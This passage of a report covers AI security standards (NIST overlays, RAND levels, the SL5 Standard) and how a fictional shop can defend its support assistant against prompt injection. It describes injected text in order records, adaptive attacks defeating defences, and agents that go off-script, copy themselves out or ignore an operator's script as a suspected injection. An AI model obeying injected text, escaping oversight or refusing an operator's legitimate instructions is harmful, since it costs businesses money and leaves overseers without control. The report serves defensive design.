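Most schemes combine a baseline of requirements with risk assessment, but in different orders. ETSI starts with the baseline and requires threat analysis as part of it, so a company that conforms also has to consider threats the other provisions may not cover. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation starts with its own risks, decides which controls it needs, and then checks them against Annex A for omissions. NIST's control overlays adapt a general catalogue to particular kinds of AI system and can be tailored further.

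Tiers are a cruder way to combine risk judgement with ready-made controls. The company makes one rough judgement about risk, which determines the set of controls it applies, as with OWASP's three levels. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) gives its examiners an illustrative method for sorting banks' AI systems into risk tiers, along with a framework of controls. Tiers save a great deal of analysis, but a single mistake can have a larger effect. A bank that puts a payments agent in too low a tier could miss a whole group of controls, whereas a mistake about a single scenario might leave out only one.

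For the bug-sorting agent, the company could sensibly start with ETSI's binding provisions, add requirements for each serious scenario, and record a reason for every baseline item it leaves out. It would still have to decide which scenarios are serious, which depends partly on how likely they are.

### The trouble with estimating likelihood

NIST suggests basing an estimate on how the organisation expects people to use the system, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, and feedback from outsiders. All of these sources provide little evidence about attacks on AI applications. Many victims don't publish what happened, and some never find out. Incident reports also don't show how many systems were in use or for how long, so nobody can calculate a probability from, for example, twenty recorded attacks on email assistants.

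Work that NIST is planning may lead to better records of AI incidents. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the resulting report, lists information sharing and evidence collection among the areas for future work. NIST also plans to examine how monitoring and logging should change to support investigations, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. These plans don't yet help a company that needs an estimate now.

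The second problem is that attackers adapt, which more data would not solve. They study defences and share what works, so past attacks are a less reliable guide to future ones than past hailstorms are for an insurer. A method that nobody used last year can become common within days of publication, and if thousands of applications rely on the same model, it may work against many of them. The likelihood of an attack also depends on what the company does. Giving an agent access to payments makes it a more attractive target, so a low number of incidents before it had that access is a poor guide to the likelihood afterwards.

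A third difficulty is that test results often don't apply outside the test setting. NIST notes that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in use, and that developers and operators may measure risk differently. It adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. In meetings, though, people can easily take a lack of data to mean that a risk is unlikely.

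Several recent proposals try to make the estimates more rigorous. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts threats into nine domains and 53 narrower types, and links them to kinds of loss, such as lost confidentiality or legal penalties. An analyst turns the relevant threats into scenarios and estimates a range for how often each will happen and a range for what it will cost. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values at random from those ranges thousands of times and adds up the losses in each run. The company can use the resulting spread of totals to decide how much money to set aside, and might choose enough to cover the losses in 95 per cent of the runs. The analyst models a control as a reduction in frequency or cost, so a manager can compare its price with the loss it is supposed to prevent.

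The simulation handles uncertainty consistently, but it can't improve the ranges the analyst enters. Huwyler's validation checked 133 incidents reported to a public database between May and November 2025 and found that each fitted one of the nine domains. This shows that the categories are broad, but it doesn't test the analyst's estimates. Testing those would require comparing predicted frequencies and losses with what later happened.

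A company also cannot use the incident counts as probabilities. Misuse accounted for 81 of the 133 cases, or 61 per cent, but Huwyler's misuse domain includes deepfakes and disinformation as well as prompt injection. The figure is therefore almost no help in estimating how often someone will attack a bug-sorting agent. The paper also describes its own data inconsistently, listing unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures in the methods section but misuse in the results.

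In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) propose a single risk score, drawing on more than 1,200 incidents that they sort into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. The score starts from likelihood multiplied by impact, with extra weight for severe outcomes. They then adjust it for where the organisation uses the system, how well it governs the system and how exposed the technology is. A final layer uses Monte Carlo simulation to model how far the score might move.

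The larger collection gives a better picture of what can go wrong, but it lacks the same denominator. Deriving a score from past incidents also doesn't show that the score predicts new ones. To test that, researchers would have to score many systems, follow them for a year or two, and see whether those with high scores were successfully attacked more often. Until someone does this, a CORTEX score is best treated as a structured way to rank concerns.

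Despite these weaknesses, numerical estimates aren't obviously worse than the alternative. Many companies instead rate risks on a coloured grid of likelihood and severity, but Huwyler cites research in which such grids gave arbitrary and inconsistent results. One person may use "unlikely" to mean once a year and another to mean once a century. Demand for figures is also growing. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) introduces a draft guide that encourages organisations to express technology risks, including those from AI, in financial terms that executives can compare with other business risks. A number at least shows what the analyst assumed, provided that the board also sees the range.

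A company can often make the decision without a good estimate of likelihood. Suppose its engineers can't agree whether someone will try to hijack the bug-sorting agent next week or in ten years. If the company would refuse to risk its publishing credentials in either case, and would lose little by removing the permission, the disagreement doesn't matter. The advice to assume that some prompt injections will succeed is useful for the same reason. It lets the company set likelihood aside and focus on severity, which it can control through permissions. The estimate matters most when the harm is moderate and the control is expensive, for example when a person would have to approve thousands of actions a day. Tests and data are worth paying for in those cases. Where no measurement exists, NIST asks organisations to document this and consider other ways of tracking the risk.

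### Who accepts the risk that remains

Under the NIST framework, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 similarly requires designated management to approve the acceptance of residual risks. The engineer who built the agent shouldn't accept these risks, because that person has an interest in its release and usually no authority over the money or reputation at stake. A summary of the NIST framework on the legal news site JD Supra recommends recording whether the organisation accepted, transferred or only slightly reduced each residual risk.

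NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, but says development and deployment should stop safely when the risk is unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already occurring. Laws and sector rules can set tighter limits. The person who accepts a risk is also rarely the only one it could harm. If the bug-sorting agent leaks the publishing credentials, the company loses some reputation and the users lose control of their computers. An executive can accept the company's loss, but that approval doesn't amount to consent from the users or anyone else who had no part in the decision.

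The problem grows when one organisation develops the system and another operates it. The developer often doesn't know how customers will use the model, and the operator, who does, may know little about the model itself. NIST therefore asks for documentation of the residual risks to both "downstream acquirers" and end users. ETSI likewise requires developers to report threats they can't resolve, because operators need the information for their own threat modelling. The operator then includes those threats in the identification step of its own risk management cycle.

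The operator has the same four options but fewer ways to reduce the risk, because it usually can't retrain the model. It can restrict the agent's permissions, require human approval for dangerous actions, choose another model or drop the project. ETSI requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, which gives the operator some evidence of its own. The parties have to agree on how to divide responsibility for the other gaps. A NIST comparison table matches NIST's outcomes on third-party risk to the ISO/IEC 42001 guidance on suppliers and on allocating responsibilities.

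A vague warning can also shift the blame without helping anyone. "The model may be vulnerable to prompt injection" is true of nearly every language model, so it doesn't help an operator plan. ETSI recommends that communications about unresolved threats describe in detail the risks, their potential impacts and the actions to take. This is only a recommendation, so an operator that wants those details should ask for them before it builds a product on the model and loses most of its bargaining power.

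## How are existing security controls adapted to AI?

A company that adds an AI application usually already has access rules, logs and backups, and people who check them. Many organisations, especially US government agencies, choose these safeguards from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. NIST and an industry task force are now adapting the catalogue to AI, because AI systems run on ordinary computers and networks and share their weaknesses.

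### Catalogue, baseline, overlay

The catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), groups controls into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control. Many controls have numbered enhancements that extend them. For example, SC-7 covers the boundary between a system and the outside world, and its enhancement SC-7(10) covers stopping information from leaking across it. NIST explains each control in a "discussion" below it, and leaves blanks in many controls for the organisation to fill, such as how often to test for leaks under SC-7(10).

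The catalogue is too long to apply whole, so NIST also publishes three security baselines, for systems of low, moderate and high impact, and a privacy baseline for all systems. Impact means how much harm a breach would do, so an organisation can choose a security baseline without estimating how often attacks will happen, which is the hardest part of risk assessment. Secureframe, a company that sells compliance software, counts 287 controls and enhancements in the moderate baseline, 138 more than in the low one.

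Tailoring then fits the baseline to the organisation. Under NIST's older guidance, reposted online as *3.2 tailoring baseline security controls*, the organisation first identifies controls it can provide once for many systems, such as guards at a data centre. It leaves out controls that don't apply, such as rules about wireless networks in a building without one. Where necessary, it substitutes a different control that gives comparable protection, and it fills in the values the catalogue leaves blank. It can also add controls. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System and Information Integrity (SI) Standard* (2025) fills the blanks in the catalogue's text with the department's own values, and adds a monitoring control to comply with a memorandum from the White House budget office.

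An overlay adapts a baseline set of security controls to a whole class of systems and is published for others to use. It can add controls that the baseline lacks, leave out those that don't apply, explain how an existing control applies, fill in a control's blanks, or change its wording. NIST's AI overlays are optional, and NIST describes them as a starting point from which organisations can borrow as much or as little as they like.

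### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST began its overlay project in 2025 under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five situations, which NIST plans to cover in four reports after an introductory volume:

| Use case | What it covers | Planned report |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | Using and fine-tuning models that forecast or classify, such as a program that screens CVs | IR 8605A |
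| Generative AI | Adapting and using models that produce text, images or other content | IR 8605B |
| AI developers | Protecting the data, models and other materials used in building AI | IR 8605C |
| Single agent | Using one AI system that takes actions with limited supervision | IR 8605D |
| Multiple agents | Using several agents that coordinate their actions | IR 8605D |

Agents come last in this order, so a company building something like the bug-sorting agent will probably wait longest for its overlay.

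Only the overlay for predictive AI has published control text. NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of it for a workshop on 14 January. To build an overlay, NIST matches the attacks in its own taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, sets aside the controls it assumes the organisation already has, and tailors the rest. The outline uses two business examples. One model analyses sensor data to predict when machines will fail. The other screens job applicants, and the company updates it after interviews and hires. The second is more exposed because anyone can submit a CV, and the outcome of that application may later influence the model.

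NIST assumes that the organisation has rated its AI system as moderate impact and has put the whole moderate baseline in place. This keeps the overlay short, but a small firm that used it as a complete checklist would miss most of the protection. The overlay may list an enhancement without its base control because NIST assumes the underlying IT system already provides that control. NIST has asked for alternatives to the baseline assumption and intends to revisit it.

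The outline works through 11 controls as examples and lists 48 more that NIST may include, from event logging to automatic voltage controls. Six of the 11 are outside the moderate baseline, so the overlay would add them. NIST rewrites the discussion of all 11 controls but doesn't change the wording of any requirement. For RA-5, on scanning for vulnerabilities, it also fills in a blank, recommending scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation still has to define.

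### Two controls made specific to AI

AC-6 requires that each user or program get only the access it needs (least privilege). NIST extends the discussion to models, data pipelines and AI agents as well as people. It suggests giving separate identities to the training pipeline, the service that runs the finished model and the programs that monitor it, and limiting each account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.

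In the hiring example, the program that scores new CVs would have no access to the records used for retraining. An attacker who took over that program could distort current scores but couldn't directly poison the next version of the model. An assessor can check this easily by listing the accounts and looking for programs that share one. However, the outline says only that organisations "consider" separate identities, so a company that used one account for everything wouldn't breach a specific rule, though it would have to defend that choice under the general principle of least privilege.

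SC-7(10) changes more when it is adapted to AI. The general control requires an organisation to prevent information leaks and to test for them. The methods in NIST's general discussion include looking for unusual volumes or types of traffic, checking that data follows the expected format, and looking for messages hidden inside other files. These methods are suited to catching an intruder who copies a database, but are much less useful against an extraction attack, because the attacker's questions and the model's answers can both look ordinary.

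For predictive AI, NIST focuses on what leaks through normal use of the application, including information about the model and its training data. A test might look for places where an attacker can insert data that later makes the model reveal more. This requires different skills from inspecting network traffic. NIST suggests basing how often to test on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is, but gives no specific frequency and no limit on how much may leak. An assessor therefore has to decide what counts as success under NIST's "prevent", as with ETSI's "withstand".

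The outline also contains an analogy that could mislead. Under SI-3(8), on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST says that software should check incoming data for system-level commands, much as it would for SQL injection. That may be reasonable for a model that only scores CVs, since it needn't take instructions from the text. It would be bad advice for a language model, given David C's objection to the SQL comparison. NIST should change this passage if it reuses the outline's text in the generative and agent overlays.

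NIST aimed to publish a first draft overlay early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the target for the introductory volume and the predictive overlay to the quarter ending in June 2026, with the whole series due in 2027 if resources allow. On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project under an executive order, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", although SI is already the catalogue's code for system and information integrity. After that change, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered nothing newer than the January outline. A company can use the outline for ideas, but a contract that required compliance with "the NIST AI overlay" would refer to an unfinished document.

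### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework, which lists the outcomes a security programme should achieve but leaves the choice of controls open. The framework groups these outcomes into categories and subcategories under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). A profile sets priorities among the outcomes for a particular purpose. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (NIST IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a draft profile for AI.

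The guidance has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting the organisation's own AI systems. "Defend" covers using AI for security work, such as sifting through alerts, and the problems this brings. "Thwart" covers attacks that other people carry out with AI. The company with the bug-sorting agent would use "Secure" for the agent, but it would need "Thwart" even if it scrapped the agent, because criminals could still use AI to write convincing emails to its staff.

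According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft has a table for each function that gives, for every subcategory, AI-specific considerations in each focus area and a proposed priority from 1 to 3. A security manager could use these to decide what to work on first, which is useful when the budget is limited, and then look in the overlays for the controls. But the priorities are general judgements about many organisations, so they can't reflect differences such as whether a company's agent can publish software or only add labels.

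The profile is at about the same stage as the overlays. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the concerns that participants raised that month, including whether the profile would stay stable over time and the need for consistent AI terms. NIST held three more online sessions in April and May. Its project page, now named *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments", and NIST has not yet released the first full public draft.

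### RAND's five security levels

Both NIST projects are for organisations that face ordinary attackers. A few AI developers have to consider attackers who would spend years and enormous sums to steal one file containing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that encode its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that someone who stole the weights of a closed model could use it without the developer's safeguards.

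The US research organisation RAND (2024) examined this problem in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and interviewed about thirty experts on which attackers could use each one. From this they defined five security levels. Each includes the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Example of an added measure |
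|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Mandatory external security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
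| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights |

The levels are useful because they tie a list of measures to a named kind of attacker. The lower levels are better supported than the higher ones, because RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what the higher levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND relied on interviews and published evidence and didn't test the levels by attacking systems built to them. It says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

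RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and the industry appears to be well below it in 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment about security.

### The SL5 Standard

In March 2026 a task force made a first attempt to turn the top level, SL5, into requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to spend. The task force wants leading developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The document is version 0.1 and, like the OWASP checklist, isn't a standard in the ISO/IEC sense. Contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI,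 but the task force notes that contributing doesn't imply endorsement. The group also plans to produce prototypes of new security measures, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an overlay on SP 800-53. For each of 43 controls, they reprint the general text, add guidance and often fill in the blanks, which they say makes the differences from existing practice easy to see. They mark one blank in SC-7 as not applicable because it concerns how the organisation separates its publicly accessible components, and an SL5 network has none. The overlay covers only measures that take years to prepare, and most controls from existing high-security baselines would also apply. The group found no direct equivalent in SP 800-53 for the construction of buildings, so they borrowed from the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets.

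The standard's version of SC-7(10), the control on leaks, is far more specific than NIST's outline for predictive AI. It requires developers to keep the weights in isolated "weight enclaves" and install hardware that physically limits how much data can leave. The limit works even if an attacker has defeated every other defence without being noticed. As a hypothetical example, if the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabit per second, copying them out would take about six months, even if the connection carried nothing else. A developer facing an attacker who can wait years might cut the limit to a tenth of that speed, which would stretch the theft to about five years.

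The limit also applies to legitimate data. A megabit per second is plenty for text, at roughly 20,000 words per second, but far too little for training one model across several data centres, which have to keep exchanging large files. Anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may become infeasible, and suggest daily delivery of updates on physical media as a speculative alternative. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits of this kind. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The standard sets no figure for the limit, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

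Limiting how much data can leave a system also protects only large secrets, and some methods for improving models fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's security levels to these methods. They mainly recommend dividing knowledge among staff so that few people hold a complete secret. At the top levels, they expect restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, which would change research jobs much more than limiting data transfer does.

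A second requirement in the SL5 Standard, based on CM-7(5), allows only tested and cryptographically signed code to run in an enclave with the model's weights, and it forbids interactive programming there. Researchers often change a line of code, look at the result and change another, but under this rule each new version would need to be tested and signed before it ran. The rule also applies to researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to the weights. Other experiments can run unreviewed code in confined environments elsewhere on the network, which considerably reduces the burden on researchers.

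The standard also specifies who may enter a facility unescorted, which PE-2(3) leaves open. Only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels may do so, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A technician from a chip supplier would need an escort throughout the visit, and the developer would have to log everything the technician did. The two-person rule makes it harder for one bribed employee to steal the weights, but the developer has to have two cleared people on every shift. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private companies can vet people well enough for this without government help.

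Few AI applications justify these measures. Even SL3 would be a waste of money for the furniture factory that forecasts its timber orders. The SL5 Standard is still a good test of the overlay method, because it shows that the same catalogue entry can serve both a routine business system and a system targeted by foreign intelligence services. The two applications of the entry differ almost entirely in the added guidance and the values filled into the blanks.

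### What reuse gains and what it can miss

Reusing existing controls saves a great deal of work because, as NIST points out, many organisations already have people and procedures for planning SP 800-53 controls and assessing whether they work. An assessor who has checked least privilege for years can check it for a training pipeline after learning what the pipeline does. A new AI-only catalogue would require new staff training, and companies would have to work out where it overlapped with the existing one. Reuse also makes it harder for an AI team to argue that ordinary security rules don't apply to it.

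Most of the controls discussed here govern who can access information and what they can do with it, but a model can cause harm even when everyone follows those rules. In NIST's hiring example, an applicant might word a CV so that the model overrates it. The applicant submits it through the proper form, the scoring program reads it using its own account, and the log records both steps. No one has exceeded their access rights, but the company interviews the wrong person. MeriTalk's article on NIST's plans for incident response also notes that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions.

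In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA defined a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An agent that obeys an injected instruction doesn't fall under the new definition, because the agencies count the attacker's text as an instruction. Their recommended practices still include least-privilege access and strict lists of permitted network connections, which limit what a misbehaving agent can reach.

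The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has a similar gap. It treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider threat, but this version contains no measures specific to that threat. The draft also extends SI-3, the control on malicious code, to poisoned training data and other hostile inputs. These inputs fit the category because, like malicious code, they are harmful material from outside. But the group accepts that the best available detection is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. A developer could install a scanner, and an assessor could confirm that it runs, without either knowing how much it misses.

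The SP 800-53 catalogue can include requirements about how a model behaves. In its outline for SA-15(1), on quality metrics, NIST suggests that an organisation set acceptable levels for a model, using resilience against known types of attack as a benchmark. NIST doesn't expect models that miss these levels to be deployed. An assessor trained on SP 800-53 can confirm that the metrics exist and that the company didn't release a model that failed them. Judging whether the metrics measure resilience requires an understanding of attacks on models, and NIST leaves the choice of metrics to the organisation.

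## How does a requirement become a design and a test?

When a standard leaves an organisation to choose its own measure of success, the choice depends on the system. For example, a fictional online shop might have a support assistant that runs on an outside supplier's language model. The assistant reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, answers questions and can issue refunds of up to €200 without staff approval. The shop's figures are illustrative, but researchers have built and tested agents that do much the same job.

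### Drawing the system and its threats

A threat model starts with the assets, the things worth attacking. The shop's assets are its money, its customers' personal data and a support service that works. The analyst then draws how data moves and marks the trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different amounts of trust. The assistant has four:

| Boundary | What crosses it | What could go wrong |
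|---|---|---|
| Customer to model | Messages | Text meant to change what the assistant does |
| Order database to model | Order records, including notes that customers typed | Hostile text, or the wrong customer's record |
| Model to payment system | Refund requests | A refund that policy forbids |
| Model to customer | Replies | Another customer's data, or a false promise |

When the model reads an order record, it also reads the delivery note, which is text that a customer typed. The shop's engineers may wrongly assume that everything in the order database is safe because the shop owns it.

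STRIDE is an established checklist for finding threats at each boundary. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts it to AI in four steps. The analyst maps the data flows and boundaries, checks each boundary against the six categories, draws attack trees and chooses mitigations by risk score. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into ways to reach it. For the shop, the goal "get money that policy forbids" might divide into a refund on someone else's order, a refund larger than the price, a second refund for the same item, and a refund to a different account.

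The risk score is likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5, and a score of 20 or more is critical. Typing hostile text into a chat window takes little expertise, so this attack gets a 5 for likelihood. If it leaks personal data, the impact is also 5 and the score is 25. If it triggers a forbidden refund of at most €200, the impact might be 3 and the score 15, which is high but not critical.

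STRIDE-AI's adapted categories are too narrow for this shop. Information disclosure becomes model inversion, the recovery of training data through queries, but the shop's main worry is that the assistant will reveal a stranger's address from the order database. Spoofing becomes a fake model service, which leaves out a customer who pretends to be someone else. The analyst should also check the original meanings of the six STRIDE categories.

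Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method on a sandboxed chatbot that read customer emails. After they cleaned up the incoming text and marked it off from the instructions, successful attacks fell from 80 to 15 per cent, and the risk score fell from 20 to 10, or "medium". That rating is too low for an assistant that can pay out money, because an attacker who succeeds 15 per cent of the time needs only a few more messages to get through.

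The threat model also has to describe the attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the design, including its defences, and keeps adjusting their attacks, but who controls neither the model's weights nor the code that enforces the rules. It treats the user's own messages as trusted, with a caveat, because much of this research concerns assistants that work for their user. The shop can't trust its users' messages, because its users include the people most likely to want an undeserved refund.

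Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reach a similar view of a furniture retailer's chatbot. They see the main danger in what customers type, and much less in the retailer's own documents, as long as those don't include product reviews. They add the less obvious case of an outsider tricking an honest customer into entering hostile text.

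### From a vague aim to two requirements

The requirement "The assistant shall resist prompt injection" can't be tested because it doesn't specify what counts as resisting. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) breaks a similar goal, "resist manipulation", into tasks such as matching known patterns, logging the attempt, rejecting the input and alerting an operator. An engineer can build and check each of these. But together they describe a detector, and the shop could install one that does all of this and still pay out the first time it misses an attack.

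The shop does better to write its requirements about the points where harm would leave the system:

1. No message may cause a refund that policy forbids.
2. No customer may see another customer's data.

Neither requirement refers to prompt injection, so a tester can watch payments and replies without having to decide whether someone manipulated the model. A mistake the model makes without being manipulated also counts as a failure.

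The shop must define "policy" exactly before anyone can test the refund requirement. Suppose it allows a refund only if the order belongs to the logged-in customer, arrived within the last 30 days and has not already been refunded in full. The money must go back to the original payment method, and the total refunded may not exceed the price paid. The €200 limit is also ambiguous, because it could apply to each refund or to each order. A limit per refund would let a customer collect €600 on one expensive order through three refunds, so the shop applies the limit to the order.

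Researchers have written similar rules. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gives a refund agent eight rules, one of which is to refund exactly the amount the eligibility check authorised. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts an agent as failing if it bends the rules after a customer threatens to complain. A program can check the refund amount by comparing two numbers, but an assessor has to read the conversation and judge why the agent gave in. The shop should prefer rules that a program can check.

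The refund requirement doesn't cover every loss. If the policy grants refunds for broken items on the customer's word, a customer who lies can get one without breaking any rule, just as they could from a human employee. The data requirement has a more serious gap. When an outsider tricks a customer into entering hostile text, the data may go from the customer's session to someone who isn't a customer. The shop should add that personal data may reach only the customer it concerns and authorised staff. It should also count hints about personal data as data, such as confirmation that a named person has placed an order.

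### Instructing the model, filtering its input or checking its actions

Researchers have proposed many designs, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 papers on defences alone. The shop's main choice is whether to rely on the model, on a filter in front of it or on ordinary code behind it.

The easiest option is to put the refund policy in the system prompt and tell the model to follow it. This handles unusual questions well, but the instructions reach the model through the same channel as the customer's text. In a small experiment in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini leaked confidential files in all five trials despite being told not to.

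Newer models resist prompt injection much better. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a chart in which the success rate against Opus 5 is 0.2 per cent for a single attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. For the best model from any other company, the rate within 15 attempts is 16.5 per cent. A good model is therefore worth paying for. But if the single-attempt rate carried over to the shop, about four of 2,000 hostile messages a year would still succeed, and more would succeed if the shop switched to a weaker model to save money.

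A model trained to distrust suspicious text can also distrust its operator's instructions. In a run reproduced in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent ignored the company's customer-retention script because it decided the script looked like a prompt injection. The agent still passed an $899 refund to a human because the amount exceeded its $500 limit.

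An input filter is a separate program, often another model, that looks for hostile text before the assistant reads it. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard in front of DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10 per cent to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. When the researchers generated new attacks against the filtered system, 8.2 per cent succeeded, a higher rate than the fixed attacks had achieved without the filter.

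The loss of usefulness is striking because, as *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) explains, PIGuard's developers trained it specifically to reduce false alarms. They measured false alarms on harmless prompts containing suspicious words, not on the work of a particular agent. Support desks are hard for any such filter because a customer who writes "forget your policy and give me my money back" is probably annoyed, not attacking the system.

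Defences that pass fixed tests have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues describe research on twelve published defences that worked on or inside the model. Attack success against most of them was originally reported as near zero, but attackers who could study each defence and adjust to it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Instructions and filters still reduce the number of incidents, but the shop can't rely on them to meet either of its requirements.

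The remaining option is to let the model request a refund and have ordinary code decide whether to grant it. The customer logs in, and the shop's software, not the model, passes the customer's identity to the order database. The database returns only that customer's orders, so the model never receives other customers' records and can't reveal them. To propose a refund, the model sends an order number and an amount to a program called a gate, which looks up the order itself, applies each rule in the policy, and then pays or refuses. The gate doesn't receive the conversation, so the wording of the conversation can't change how it applies the policy.

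*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published parallel. Its system keeps a structured record of what the agent has looked up and checks that record before any action that changes something. For a retail shop, the system uses twelve checks, including whether the order belongs to the logged-in customer and whether the refund goes to a payment method on record. In an airline example, a simulated customer demanded that the agent cancel a ticket that didn't qualify for cancellation. The model tried to cancel it even though the policy was in its prompt, and the system blocked the action.

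The shop would have to change one feature of this design before using it for security. The gate that Uddin and colleagues built treats a missing record as a violation only when a rule demands explicit evidence. That is sensible for helping honest customers, but a security gate should refuse whenever it can't confirm that a refund is allowed.

A gate doesn't control what the assistant says. It can block a refund that the model has just promised, leaving the shop with an angry customer who has a screenshot of the promise. The shop can reduce this problem by having the gate, not the model, write the message announcing the outcome. To protect customers who enter text written by an outsider, the shop can also strip the assistant's replies of links and images that point to other websites.

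### What the stronger designs cost

Enforcing business rules in code does not necessarily make an assistant less useful. Palumbo and colleagues wrote refund and order rules in a formal language and enforced them outside the model. Three models from different companies completed 87.4 per cent of simulated retail support tasks with enforcement and 86.3 per cent without. The results in *LedgerAgent* are more mixed. In its main comparison, retail success rose for all three models, in one case from 33.6 to 58.1 per cent, but single-attempt success on telecom tasks fell for all three. Some of the gains probably come from the tidier record rather than the gate. Neither evaluation included customers trying to defeat the design.

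Tests with hostile text show larger losses. Most use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which hostile instructions appear in material the agent reads. *AgentDojo* (2024) defines the attack success rate as the share of attacked runs in which the attacker gets what they want, and benign utility as the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody attacks. Palumbo and colleagues measured both for GPT-4o under four arrangements:

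| Arrangement | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.2% | 79.0% |
| A model preselects the tools each task needs | 4.2% | 72.4% |
| Code checks where each action and its details came from | 1.7% | 57.3% |
| Code blocks consequential actions after untrusted text | 1.5% | 32.2% |

The strictest arrangement uses rules from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). The system labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Once the model has read untrusted text, the code refuses any action that could do damage. To keep the agent useful, the system can hide untrusted text from the main model and pass it to a second model that has no tools. In the paper's own tests, successful attacks fell from 152 with an ordinary agent to none. The share of banking tasks completed also fell, from 98.8 to 52.5 per cent, partly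 because many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A stronger reasoning model reversed some of this loss in performance, raising success on travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the general principle behind such designs, which is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Applied literally, this would prevent the shop's assistant from issuing any refunds, because every refund begins with a message from an untrusted customer. With the gate, a hostile message can still trigger a refund, but only one that the customer was entitled to anyway.

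One of their patterns, the action selector, takes this further. The model only translates a message into one item from a fixed list, such as "send a link to the last order", and never receives the action's result. The shop could use this pattern for refunds and let the model talk more freely about sofas. The drawback is that the assistant rejects reasonable requests that the developers didn't anticipate.

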